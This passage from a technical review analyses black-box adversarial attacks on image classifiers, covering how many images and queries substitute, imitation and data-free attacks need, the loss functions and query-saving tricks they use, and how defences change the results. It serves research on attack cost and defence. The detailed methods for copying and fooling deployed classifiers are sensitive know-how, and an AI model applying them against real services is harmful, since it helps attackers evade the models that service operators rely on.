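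Papernot and colleagues conclude that a substitute's accuracy and its success are not strongly correlated. The 2025 paper *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* reports a positive correlation on CIFAR-10, but there both figures rose with the number of queries.

The budget affected these results more than the number of images did. In a separate MNIST test on a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, attacks succeeded 22.35% of the time at a budget of 0.25 and 85.22% of the time at 0.5. The substitute's design also mattered. With 150 starting images and a budget of 0.4, success ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine designs. The best one was a copy of the target's design, and the three worst had no convolutional layers. Papernot and colleagues call the effect of design limited, which seems fair only for substitutes with convolutional layers.

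### More queries from the same hundred images

Papernot and colleagues also attacked MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They kept the starting set at 100 images and varied the number of queries, which shows how much queries can add without new images. Their substitutes were a neural network and logistic regression, a much simpler model with a single layer.

Doubling quickly becomes expensive, so they added a way to limit it. After the first few rounds, the attacker makes shifted copies of only a fixed number of randomly chosen images. With n starting images, m normal rounds and r chosen images in each later round, k rounds cost

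n × 2^m + r × (k − m)

queries. With 100 starting images, three normal rounds and 400 chosen images per later round, six rounds cost 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, and ten rounds cost 3,600 instead of 102,400. They also reversed the direction of the shift every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside the valid range.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
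|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With a neural substitute, going from 800 to 6,400 queries raised success by 9 points against Amazon and 13 against Google. The refinements achieved most of that gain with less than a third of the queries. Against Amazon, the logistic substitute gained little from queries beyond the first 800. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, so this result is weak evidence of how many queries a neural target would take.

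All of these targets classify small greyscale digits, and a perturbation budget of 0.3 is nearly five times the 16/255 now common on ImageNet. The results show that a hundred images can be enough when the task is easy and the perturbation budget is large.

### From 1% to 100% of the training set

In 2020, Mahmood and colleagues measured how the number of images affects a substitute attack. They gave the attacker 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training images and ran a version of the Papernot attack with each share. The targets were a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, with 92.78% accuracy on clean images, and a VGG-16 trained on Fashion-MNIST, with 93.56%. The substitute was a small convolutional network that learned only from the target's hard labels. To compare the shares, they used untargeted MIM, the strongest of their six white-box methods when the attacker had the full training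 set.

The paper doesn't give a query count, but we can estimate one from the algorithm. It labels, trains and augments four times, and the copies from the last augmentation are never labelled. If each augmentation doubles the set by keeping the earlier images, as in the original attack, the last labelled set is eight times the size of the starting set. The table uses that figure. Counting the fourth doubling too would give twice as many queries.

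| Share of training set | CIFAR-10 images | Estimated queries | Target accuracy | Fashion-MNIST images | Estimated queries | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4,000 | 79.3% | 600 | 4,800 | 47.5% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 100,000 | 59.7% | 15,000 | 120,000 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 200,000 | 42.6% | 30,000 | 240,000 | 10.7% |
| 75% | 37,500 | 300,000 | 39.2% | 45,000 | 360,000 | 11.4% |
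| 100% | 50,000 | 400,000 | 25.9% | 60,000 | 480,000 | 11.1% |

The attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy in the table, because the test images must have been ones the target classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, the weakest attacks in the same experiment could not have left the CIFAR-10 target with up to 99.5% accuracy, well above its accuracy on clean images in general. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rises from 20.7% to 40.3%, 57.4%, 60.8% and 74.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, it goes from 52.5% to 86.5%, 89.3%, 88.6% and 88.9%.

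The Fashion-MNIST curve is flat from 15,000 images onwards, as the later differences are smaller than the margin of error. That margin is about 2 points per figure if there were 1,000 test images, which the rounding suggests. The curve must level off somewhere between 600 and 15,000 images, but the experiment has no measurements in that range, so an attacker who needs 80% success might need 2,000 images or 10,000.

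On CIFAR-10, attack success was still rising at 50,000 images, the full training set. It rose by only 3.4 points between 25,000 and 37,500 images, then by 13.3 points over the last 12,500. Doubling the set from 12,500 to 25,000 images added 17.1 points, and doubling it again added 16.7. By interpolation, the attacker would need about 18,500 images to reach 50% success, while fewer than 600 were enough on Fashion-MNIST. Success on CIFAR-10 did not reach 80% at any training set size.

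The paper doesn't report training the substitutes more than once for each share, so an unlucky run could explain the weak result at 75%. The experiment also can't separate the effect of images from that of queries, because both grow by the same factor. And the images are leaked training data, so new images from the same source might be less useful.

Another of the paper's tests helps separate the effect of images from that of queries. The attacker had the full training set with its original labels but couldn't query the target. MIM then succeeded 61.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.9% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 74.1% and 88.9% when the attacker could also send queries. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with queries reached 86.5% with only a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with queries needed about three quarters of the images to match the attacker who had the full set but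 no queries.

### The white-box method changes the answer

Mahmood and colleagues repeated every attack with the other white-box methods, and some of those curves have a different shape. On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM succeeded 71.0% of the time with 1% of the images, compared with 52.5% for MIM. Its success rate peaked at 89.2% with 25% of the images, then fell steadily to 76.6% with all of them. On CIFAR-10, FGSM also succeeded more often than MIM with 1% and 25% of the images, but less often with 75% and 100%.

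An attacker with few images may therefore do better with FGSM than with the more complex MIM. This is probably because a substitute trained on little data gives unreliable gradients, and MIM's repeated steps fit those errors more closely than FGSM's single step. Choosing the white-box method using the full training set, as Mahmood and colleagues did, can therefore make small sets look less useful than they are.

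The Carlini-Wagner attack hardly benefited from more data. On CIFAR-10, its untargeted version never succeeded more than 1.4% of the time, even with all 50,000 images. The attack searches for the smallest change that fools the substitute, and a change that small seldom fools another network.

Targeted attacks need far more data than untargeted ones to reach the same success rate, if they can reach it at all. With MIM on CIFAR-10, the targeted success rate rose from 2.4% with 1% of the images to 22.3% with all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 12.4% to 57.7% with three quarters of the images, then fell to 54.0% with the full set. The paper presumably counts a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier predicts the chosen class, which fits the large gap between its targeted and untargeted results.

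### Why defended targets have different curves

The experiment was mainly meant to test nine defences, each with its own curve. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for the undefended network and three defended ones, again with untargeted MIM.

| Share of training set | Undefended | Odds | BUZz-8 | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 22.5% |
| 25% | 40.3% | 24.2% | 2.9% | 66.1% |
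| 50% | 57.4% | 38.9% | 5.3% | 81.5% |
| 75% | 60.8% | 41.2% | 5.8% | 85.1% |
| 100% | 74.1% | 42.2% | 7.4% | 86.5% |

Odds and BUZz can reject an input instead of classifying it. Odds adds random noise to copies of the input and checks whether the network's outputs shift in a way typical of adversarial examples. BUZz passes the input through several networks, each with its own secret transformation, and rejects it unless they all give it the same label.

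An altered image that the target rejects counts as a failed attack, even if the network behind the check would have misclassified it. Rejections also reduce the attacker's training data, because Mahmood and colleagues leave rejected inputs out of the substitute's training set. An attacker with 50,000 images may get labels for far fewer, and the shifted copies from the augmentation step are probably the most likely to be rejected.

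Comparing this attacker with one who can't query shows the effect of losing training data. Queries raised the attack's success rate by 12.5 points against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, but by only 3.9 points against Odds, from 38.3% to 42.2%. Against BUZz-8, the attack did slightly better without queries (10.8%) than with them (7.4%). Both defenses also reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images compared with the undefended network, BUZz-8 by 17 points and Odds by 21.

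The k-WTA defence replaces the network's activation functions with ones that hide its gradient from white-box attackers, but it made the substitute attack easier. With a quarter of the training set, the attack succeeded 66.1% of the time, 26 percentage points more than against the undefended network. ADP, which trains a group of networks to differ in their less likely answers, showed a similar success curve, reaching 58.8% with the same amount of data. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the k-WTA result to its slightly lower accuracy on clean images, which came from using different software. That difference in accuracy seems too small to explain a 26-point gap. They have no explanation for the ADP result.

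Both curves begin to flatten at about 25,000 images, while the curve for the undefended network keeps rising. The need for a full training set may therefore be specific to that ResNet-56 rather than true of CIFAR-10 in general.

A curve can also be flat because the target already misclassifies many clean images. The strongest version of BaRT, which applies ten random transformations to each image, is only about 49% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack's apparent success rate against it was 53.2% with 1% of the training set and 61.8% with all of it, but many of those errors would have occurred without an attack.

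Adversarial training, in which the target learns from adversarial examples as well as clean images, can almost completely stop the attack. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST target on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. Adversarial images crafted on the substitute with the same budget fooled the substitute 93.55% of the time, but the target only 1.31% of the time. With a training budget of 0.15, the same attack fooled the target 38.54% of the time. More in-domain images might make the substitute more accurate without making it vulnerable to the same alterations as the target.

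### Pre-trained substitutes

An attacker can avoid collecting images by downloading a pretrained network, which is the usual choice against ImageNet classifiers. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues measured how well this works, using a ResNet-50 substitute and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The targets were five defences and seven other undefended networks, three convolutional and four based wholly or partly on transformers.

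The averages below cover only the seven undefended networks hidden from the attacker. The published averages also include the defended models and the ResNet-50, which isn't a hidden target.

| Goal | Method | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | MIM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| Untargeted | MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
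| Untargeted | OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Targeted | Logit | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| Targeted | OPS | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 23.7% |
| Targeted | L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 77.6% |

MEF searches for altered images that stay adversarial when their pixels change a little more. OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, and L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step. The Logit attack raises the substitute's output for the chosen class over 300 iterations.

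With the same substitute and the same budget, average untargeted success rises from 34.3% with MIM to 96.5% with OPS. That is a larger gain than the CIFAR-10 attacker of 2020 got from a hundred times more images. The early experiments used FGSM, BIM or MIM, so their image counts probably overstate what an attacker would need today. Finding out by how much would take a new experiment, because results with a pre-trained ResNet-50 don't show how well OPS works on a substitute trained with 500 images. The newer methods also take more computation, since many calculate several gradients per step.

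Some defences still reduce these rates. OPS succeeds 88.9% of the time against DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model before classifying them, but 60.9% of the time against an adversarially trained network. Even the lower figure overstates the attack's success, because the benchmark's formula also counts pictures that the network misclassifies without any attack. FGSM, BIM and MIM all score about 40% against the same network, which suggests that there are many such pictures. Targeted L2T stays below 3% against four of the five defences.

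The attacker also benefits from the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images used to train the substitute. The targets were trained on ImageNet too, so their images and classes match the substitute's almost perfectly. Jalwana and colleagues set out to avoid this overlap. An attacker facing a company's private classifier may not find a public model that matches it so well, in which case the benchmark's rates would be too optimistic.

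Some methods in the benchmark need images as well as the downloaded network. Admix blends the picture being attacked with images from other classes, DRA trains the substitute further before the attack, and LTP trains a separate generator to produce the changes. The benchmark's results don't include the images used in these steps, so it would be wrong to list these methods as needing no new images.

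Even when an attack does collect images, the reported number may leave out those used for pre-training. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy models, notes that researchers commonly start a substitute from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. If 500 images are reported for such an attack, those are in addition to the more than one million used for pre-training. Small sets of original data can also go unreported. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) avoids this in its survey by counting an attack as requiring original data even if it uses less than 5% of it. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, five times as many as Mahmood and colleagues gave their weakest attacker.

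## How many images an imitation attack needs

The evidence on imitation attacks comes almost entirely from one paper, which tested two amounts of data. With 9,500 in-domain images, Zhou and colleagues fooled their MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets on more than 99% of new images. With 200 images and about the same distortion, the rates were 71% for MNIST and 65% for CIFAR-10. Both attacks used few images for such high rates, but the one with 9,500 images also sent about 17 million queries.

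In this section, "the copy" is the network the imitation attacker trains, and "the substitute" is the ordinary network Zhou and colleagues compared it with.

### Training the copy

The generator G changes a real image x into x̂ = x + G(x). The attacker then compares the output of the copy, D, for x̂ with the target's label. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a game between the generator and the copy, with the target as referee.

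They write the value of the game for two classes, 0 and 1:

V = −y · log D(x̂) − (1 − y) · log(1 − D(x̂))

Here y is the target's label for x̂, and D(x̂) is the probability the copy assigns to class 1. V is the cross-entropy error with the target's label in place of the true one. It is zero when the copy assigns probability 1 to the target's label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The attacker trains the copy to minimize V and the generator to maximize it.

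Zhou and colleagues found the generator harder to train than the copy, and its loss fluctuated when the copy got too far ahead. They therefore gave the generator this loss to minimise:

e^(−V) + α · ‖G(x)‖

The second term penalises large disturbances. For a single image, the first term, e^(−V), is the probability that the copy gives to the target's label. V is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The first term stays between 0 and 1, whereas −V could fall without limit. It also changes fastest with V where copy and target agree, so images that the copy already gets right have the most influence on the generator's training.

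The target returns only a hard label, so the attacker can't compute how a small change to x̂ would affect the target's output, and the generator's gradient comes from the copy alone. In effect, the generator learns to make adversarial examples for the copy, and the target's labels then correct the copy's mistakes. Suppose a disturbance changes the copy's label for a picture from cat to dog. If the target's label is still cat, the copy learns to ignore that disturbance, but if it also changes to dog, the copy's boundary was already in the right place.

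This is close to what *Attackers Can Do Better* calls adversarial augmentation, in which the attacker queries the target with adversarial examples made using the substitute. Papernot and colleagues' doubling method keeps every input it makes, whereas the imitation attack makes new inputs from the same images on each pass through the data, and Zhou and colleagues ran 1,800 passes.

### Why the disturbances have to be small

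Let r₁ be the largest change the finished attack may make to an image, and r₂ the largest change the generator may make during training. Zhou and colleagues argue that r₂ should be at least as large as r₁. If the copy and the target agree on every input within r₂ of an image, then any altered version within r₁ that fools the copy also fools the target. If r₂ were smaller, the attack could move the image into a region where the attacker has never compared the two networks. A much larger r₂ would waste queries on inputs that the attack will never use.

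The penalty α discourages large disturbances but doesn't cap their size. The paper gives no value for α or r₂, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose them.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that a copy which always agrees with the target would give the same success rate as a white-box attack. Matching labels don't guarantee this, because white-box methods follow the copy's gradient, and two networks can return the same labels while their gradients differ. The copy also learns only from the disturbed images it receives, a tiny sample of the possible inputs around each image, and must then work on images it has never seen. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely it matches a white-box attack.

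### 9,500 images against a full training set

Zhou and colleagues trained the copy on 9,500 images from the standard test set, without their human labels, and kept the other 500 for evaluation. The MNIST target was a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR-10 target was a VGG-16. The substitute used the target's entire training set with the original labels (60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) but made no queries to the target.

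The copy and the substitute had the same design, a slightly larger convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, so the difference between them is not due to architecture. The paper's text calls the CIFAR-10 copy a "ResNet-16", but the copy's results are identical to those listed elsewhere for ResNet-50.

The table shows success rates with BIM. The numbers in brackets are the average distance between the original and altered images, measured with the Frobenius norm, which is the same as L2 for a single image.

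| Dataset and goal | White-box | Substitute, full training set | Copy, 9,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 86.52% (3.45) | 45.47% (3.45) | 70.62% (3.21) |
| MNIST, targeted | 39.96% (3.45) | 14.03% (3.45) | 28.51% (3.53) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 98.96% (1.08) | 47.27% (1.01) | 97.06% (1.14) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 67.82% (0.92) | 14.38% (0.83) | 62.56% (0.95) |

The other white-box methods gave these untargeted rates:

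| Method | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, substitute | MNIST, copy | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, substitute | CIFAR-10, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.90% | 57.55% | 75.45% | 84.87% | 39.29% | 81.30% |
| PGD | 65.79% | 28.17% | 49.70% | 67.44% | 30.25% | 67.02% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.89% | 38.63% | 66.00% | 97.69% | 38.66% | 70.40% |

The copy beat the substitute in all sixteen comparisons across both goals, by 8 to 50 percentage points. With only 500 test images, the smallest of these gaps could be partly due to chance, but most are far too large for chance to explain.

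Zhou and colleagues describe the copy's success rate as close to that of a white-box attack. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, this is true of three of the four methods, but with the Carlini-Wagner attack the copy's rate was 27 percentage points lower. On MNIST, it was 7 to 16 points lower. The gap is probably largest for Carlini-Wagner because that attack makes a change just large enough to cross the copy's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie slightly further away.

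PGD did much worse than BIM even with white-box access, although the two methods are nearly the same and their average distortions were similar. This suggests that the PGD settings were poor, so the BIM results are a better guide to what the copy can do.

The substitute's low success rate on CIFAR-10 looks plausible. Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the full CIFAR-10 training set and no queries, and BIM succeeded 54.7% of the time against their ResNet-56. But a benchmark by Wang and colleagues showed that newer white-box methods transfer far better than BIM, which dates from 2016. Using them could shrink the copy's 50-point lead on CIFAR-10, because the copy already succeeded 97% of the time with BIM and had little room to improve.

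### The choice of copy

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with copies of different sizes, keeping the images and the distortion the same. On CIFAR-10, untargeted BIM succeeded 81.72% of the time with a VGG-13 copy, 96.85% with a VGG-16 and 97.06% with a ResNet-50. On MNIST, the small, medium and large copies gave 61.17%, 57.75% and 70.62%.

They conclude that larger copies mostly work better. On MNIST, this was true only of the largest copy. The small copy beat the medium one with all three methods tested, even though the medium copy had the same design as the target, which should have been an advantage. An attacker who picked the wrong design would need more images to reach a given success rate, and wouldn't know which design was wrong without testing on the target.

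### The same images with a larger distortion

The paper's comparison with query-based attacks includes a second set of BIM results for 9,500 training images. On MNIST, untargeted success on new images is 99.52% in this set, compared with 70.62% in the first comparison. The main reported difference is the average distance, which rose from 3.21 to 4.94.

This has an awkward consequence for anyone reading image requirements off the tables:

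| Images for training | Average distance | Untargeted BIM success on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.94 | 71.03% |
| 9,500 | 3.21 | 70.62% |
| 9,500 | 4.94 | 99.52% |

With the same distortion, an attack using 9,500 images does 28 points better than one using 200. The first two rows show similar results because the attack with 200 images used about 50% more distortion, which helped as much as having 47 times as many images.

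Targeted attacks were even more sensitive to distance. With 9,500 MNIST images, targeted success rose from 28.51% at a distance of 3.53 to 82.62% at 5.41. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 62.56% at 0.95 to 85.62% at 1.19. Untargeted success on CIFAR-10 rose only from 97.06% to 99.58% because it was already close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues don't say whether both sets of results come from the same trained copy, so a difference in training could account for part of the change. The distances are also averages, so one image may have changed much more than another. The success rates therefore don't show how many images the attack could get misclassified if each had to stay within a fixed distance of the original.

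The CIFAR-10 distortions are fairly small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 1.29 is the same as changing each of them by about 0.023, or 6 on the 0-to-255 scale. On MNIST, a distance of 4.94 is the same as changing every pixel by 0.18, or 45 on that scale.

### 200 images

In another test, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker 20 images of each class from the test set. They compared the imitation attack with a rerun of the Papernot attack on the same number of images, with unlimited queries for both. The table gives the accuracy of the two trained networks on other test images, followed by untargeted success rates.

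| | MNIST, Papernot attack | MNIST, imitation | CIFAR-10, Papernot attack | CIFAR-10, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.43% | 97.68% | 29.83% | 71.09% |
| BIM | 14.08% | 71.03% | 2.31% | 64.50% |
| FGSM | 9.41% | 45.17% | 3.15% | 45.59% |
| PGD | 2.63% | 14.81% | 2.73% | 20.80% |

Larger changes to the images don't explain why the imitation attack succeeds more often than the Papernot attack. With BIM, the two attacks had equal average distances on MNIST, and the imitation attack made smaller changes on CIFAR-10 (1.32 against 1.66). With targeted BIM, Zhou and colleagues report success rates of 26.65% for the imitation attack and 2.51% for the Papernot attack on MNIST, and 23.06% and 1.14% on CIFAR-10.

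An accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10 is remarkable for a network that started with 20 real images per class and no pre-training, and it is the result in the paper that most needs replicating. The perturbed versions of those images must have provided a lot of information about how the target classifies quite different ones.

### A curve with two points

Together, the tests with 200 and 9,500 images give a rough curve of success against the number of images, though Zhou and colleagues didn't draw one. The table below uses BIM results with similar distortion from separate tables in their paper.

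| Dataset and goal | 200 images | 9,500 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 71.03% (4.94) | 99.52% (4.94) |
| MNIST, targeted | 26.65% (5.01) | 82.62% (5.41) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 64.50% (1.32) | 99.58% (1.29) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 23.06% (1.23) | 85.62% (1.19) |

A set of 200 images must double about five and a half times to reach 9,500. If success rises by the same amount with each doubling, an untargeted attack gains 5 percentage points per doubling on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. It would reach 90% with about 2,600 MNIST images or 3,300 CIFAR-10 images. A targeted attack would reach 50% with about 1,000 images on either dataset.

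These are guesses from a straight line between two data points. Success can't go above 100%, so the real curve probably rises quickly at first and then flattens, and the attacker would then need fewer images than estimated here. The data are consistent with 90% untargeted success at 1,000 images or at 5,000. Tests with 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 images, all with the same number of queries, would settle the question.

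The two existing tests probably used different numbers of queries. At 1,800 passes, 200 images take 360,000 queries and 9,500 images take 17.1 million. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many queries the 200-image test used, so some of the gain from 9,500 images may come from extra queries.

The comparison with query-based attacks also includes results for the images used to train the copy. Untargeted BIM fooled the CIFAR-10 target on 99.87% of those images and 99.58% of new ones, and the targeted rates were 87.76% and 85.62%. A copy trained on 9,500 images therefore works almost as well on new images. The paper doesn't make this comparison for 200 images, where the gap would probably be larger.

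### Why the Papernot attack did so badly

Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute from 150 MNIST images that had 81.20% accuracy, and FGSM on that substitute fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues reran the experiment starting from 200 images, their substitute was almost as accurate, at 80.43%, but FGSM succeeded only 9.41% of the time.

The size of the changes is part of the explanation. Papernot and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, while the average distance in the rerun was 5.10. The real difference is smaller than this, because most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can't get any darker. If half the pixels stay as they are, a budget of 0.3 gives a distance of 5.9, and a distance of 5.10 corresponds to a budget of 0.26, compared with 0.18 if every pixel changes.

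A modest reduction in the budget can greatly lower an attack's success rate. Against an MNIST target they trained themselves, Papernot and colleagues had 22.35% success at a budget of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5. A rate of 9% at a budget of around 0.2 is roughly consistent with those results.

The targets also differed. MetaMind's classifier had 94.97% accuracy, which is low for MNIST, and it may have been easier to fool. Against the target of Zhou and colleagues, FGSM succeeded 82.90% of the time at a distance of 5.17 even with white-box access, so even a very good substitute could hardly have reached 84% there.

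Poor settings may explain the rest. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many rounds of doubling they ran, how large the steps were or which network they used as the substitute. The choice of network alone made a large difference in the original tests.

The CIFAR-10 results add to this doubt. Mahmood and colleagues ran a version of the same attack with 500 CIFAR-10 images and roughly 4,000 queries, and it succeeded 23.4% of the time with BIM and 24.9% with FGSM. The rerun, with 200 images and unlimited queries, succeeded only 2.31% and 3.15% of the time. The targets differed, and the perturbation budgets may have too, but 300 extra images seem unlikely to explain an eight- to tenfold difference.

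The comparison at 200 images therefore shows that the imitation attack did much better than this particular rerun of the Papernot attack. To show that it does better in general, an experimenter would first have to reproduce roughly the original 84% at a budget of 0.3, then lower the budget for both attacks together.

### Fewer images or more queries?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their attack needs less training data than substitute attacks. But in the main test, the substitute used 50,000 or 60,000 images and no queries, while the copy used 9,500 images and 17.1 million queries. Because the number of images and the number of queries both changed, the test can't show which made the difference. The abstract's claim of success "with no query" refers only to the stage after training.

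The generator is a third change. The copy might have done just as well with random disturbances, as long as the target labelled enough of them. Four more runs would separate these effects for CIFAR-10:

| Run | Images | Labels | Queries | Already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data substitute | 50,000 | original | 0 | yes |
| Small substitute | 9,500 | original | 0 | no |
| Small substitute with the target's labels | 9,500 | target's | 9,500 | no |
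| Copy with random disturbances | 9,500 | target's | 17.1 million | no |
| Imitation attack | 9,500 | target's | 17.1 million | yes |
| Imitation attack on the full set | 50,000 | target's | 17.1 million | no |

The full-data and small substitutes differ only in their training images, so comparing them shows how much the extra 40,500 images help without queries. Training the small substitute on the target's labels shows how much those labels help on clean images. Random disturbances then add the large number of queries. They should be the same size as the generator's, so that any further gain from the imitation attack is due to the generator. The last run uses 342 queries per image instead of 1,800, which shows whether more images still help when the total number of queries is fixed.

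The run with random disturbances is the most important test of the claim that the imitation attack needs fewer images. If it matches the imitation attack, the reduction comes from sending millions of queries, and any substitute attack could reduce its image count the same way. If it does much worse, the generator does get more out of each image.

The small substitute should also use a training method that suits small sets, because Li and colleagues found that the training task matters a great deal when there are few images. A badly trained small substitute would make the imitation attack look better than it is.

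The nearest thing to these controls is the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, which used the doubling method instead of a generator. These are its untargeted BIM results:

| Attacker | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set, no queries | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| Full training set, with queries | 61.3% | 87.7% |
| A quarter of the training set, with queries | 36.2% | 85.9% |

As with MIM, queries more than made up for losing three quarters of the images on Fashion-MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10. There, an attacker with 12,500 images and roughly 100,000 queries did 18 points worse than one with 50,000 images and no queries. Zhou and colleagues reached 97% with even fewer images, but sent about 170 times as many queries. The generator, the extra queries and differences in the targets and budgets could each explain a good part of the improvement.

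The type of image also matters. Zhou and colleagues' experiment gives only narrow support to their claim that the attacker's images don't need to coincide with the target's training data. The 9,500 images weren't in the training set, but they came from the same source, in the same format, with the same ten classes. This was still a harder condition than the substitute's, since the substitute was trained on the target's own training images. The paper has no test with photographs from another source, so its image counts apply only to an attacker who can sample from the target's own distribution.

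### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated either the 9,500-image or the 200-image result, and no later study appears to have varied the number of real images in this kind of attack. This may be because few generator-based attacks use real images. Of the 44 papers on copying image classifiers listed in *Attackers Can Do Better*, 15 use a generator, and 13 of those train on artificial images only. The other two start from real images, which for one of them can come from the target's problem domain, but neither uses the target's original data.

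*DaST* and *DST* (2022) also train a generator and a copy of the target against each other, but without real images. *DaST*, which has the same lead author as the imitation attack, replaces x + G(x) with G(z), where z is random noise, so the generator produces the whole image instead of a change to a real one. *DST* also starts from noise, and it compares the target's answers to several inputs at once to learn how they relate.

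*MEGA* (2022) describes an earlier method of this kind, DFME, which measures disagreement by adding up the differences between the two networks' probabilities for every class. DFME therefore needs the target's probabilities, while the imitation attack needs only its labels. The exact gradient for DFME's generator also depends on the target's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The imitation attack avoids this problem by treating the target's label as fixed.

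As the generator changes, so do the inputs it makes, and the copy can forget what it learned from earlier ones. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) addresses this by storing old inputs with the target's labels and continuing to train the copy on a random selection of them. The imitation attack may have the same weakness, and an attacker could use the same fix without extra queries, since the target has already labelled the stored inputs. The attack's real images probably limit the forgetting somewhat, because every disturbed input stays close to one of them, but nobody seems to have tested whether storing old inputs would reduce the number of images or queries the attack needs.

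## Training a substitute without in-domain images

An attacker with no images from the target's own distribution can use proxy or synthetic images instead. Proxy images are real pictures from another source, such as bird photographs sent to a vehicle classifier. Synthetic images come from a generator, which may start from random noise alone. The attacker queries the target to label the images, often millions of times, and trains the substitute, or "copy", on its answers.

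### How DaST makes its images

Because DaST's generator starts from noise instead of a real image, it can easily get stuck on a few classes. If the target labels nearly all its images as trousers, the copy learns a lot about trousers and little else. DaST therefore gives the generator a separate branch for each class. In each round of training, the attacker draws random noise z and a class number n. Branch n turns the noise into a rough image, and layers common to all branches finish it. Training then goes on as in the imitation attack, except that the generator also has to keep its images in the intended class. Its loss has a term for each aim:

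e^(−d) + α · CE(D(G(z, n)), n)

The first term is the same as in the imitation attack, where d is the gap between the copy's output and the target's. The second term is the label-control loss, the cross-entropy between the copy's output and class n, and α is 0.2. This term would ideally use the target's output, but the gradient again has to come from the copy, so the control over classes is limited by how well the copy matches the target.

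With hard labels, d is the same cross-entropy as in the imitation attack. With scores, it is the distance between the two networks' lists of probabilities.

In *DaST*, training runs for a set number of iterations or until the copy's accuracy and attack success stop rising. An attacker with no real images can't measure that accuracy, so they would probably have to fix the number of iterations in advance.

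### DaST against a baseline with the full training set

These tests use the same kinds of network as the imitation attack's main test, so on CIFAR-10 a ResNet-50 copy attacks a VGG-16. The baseline is again a network with the same design as the copy, trained on the target's whole training set without queries. The numbers in brackets are average distances.

| Dataset and attack | Baseline, full training set | DaST, scores | DaST, hard labels |
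|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted FGSM | 59.72% (5.40) | 69.76% (5.41) | 35.74% (5.40) |
| MNIST, untargeted BIM | 85.70% (4.80) | 96.36% (4.81) | 64.61% (4.82) |
| MNIST, untargeted PGD | 37.93% (3.98) | 53.99% (3.99) | 23.22% (3.98) |
| MNIST, targeted BIM | 37.83% (4.90) | 57.22% (4.87) | 29.18% (4.87) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted FGSM | 39.10% (1.54) | 39.63% (1.54) | 22.65% (1.54) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted BIM | 59.18% (1.01) | 59.71% (1.18) | 28.42% (1.19) |
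| CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD | 35.40% (1.02) | 29.10% (1.10) | 17.80% (1.10) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted BIM | 17.43% (1.00) | 20.22% (1.18) | 15.26% (1.16) |

When the target model returned class scores, DaST beat the MNIST baseline by 10 to 16 points in untargeted attacks without using any real digits. On CIFAR-10, it roughly matched the baseline. The BIM result overstates DaST's performance, because its images had 17% more distortion than the baseline's. However, the two were also about level with FGSM, where distortion was equal.

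With hard labels, DaST scored below the baseline in every row. On CIFAR-10 it scored 28.42%, less than half of what the imitation attack scored with 200 real images and slightly more distortion.

A lead of a few points over this baseline also means little, because the baseline's success rate seems to vary between papers. Zhou and colleagues tested what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 baseline in their imitation paper. With BIM and the same average distance, it succeeded 47.27% of the time, 12 points less than here.

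### A poor copy that attacked well

The CIFAR-10 substitute trained with scores classified only 25.15% of test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. BIM attacks built on it still fooled the target 59.71% of the time, about as often as those built on a baseline trained on 50,000 labelled images, which must have been far more accurate.

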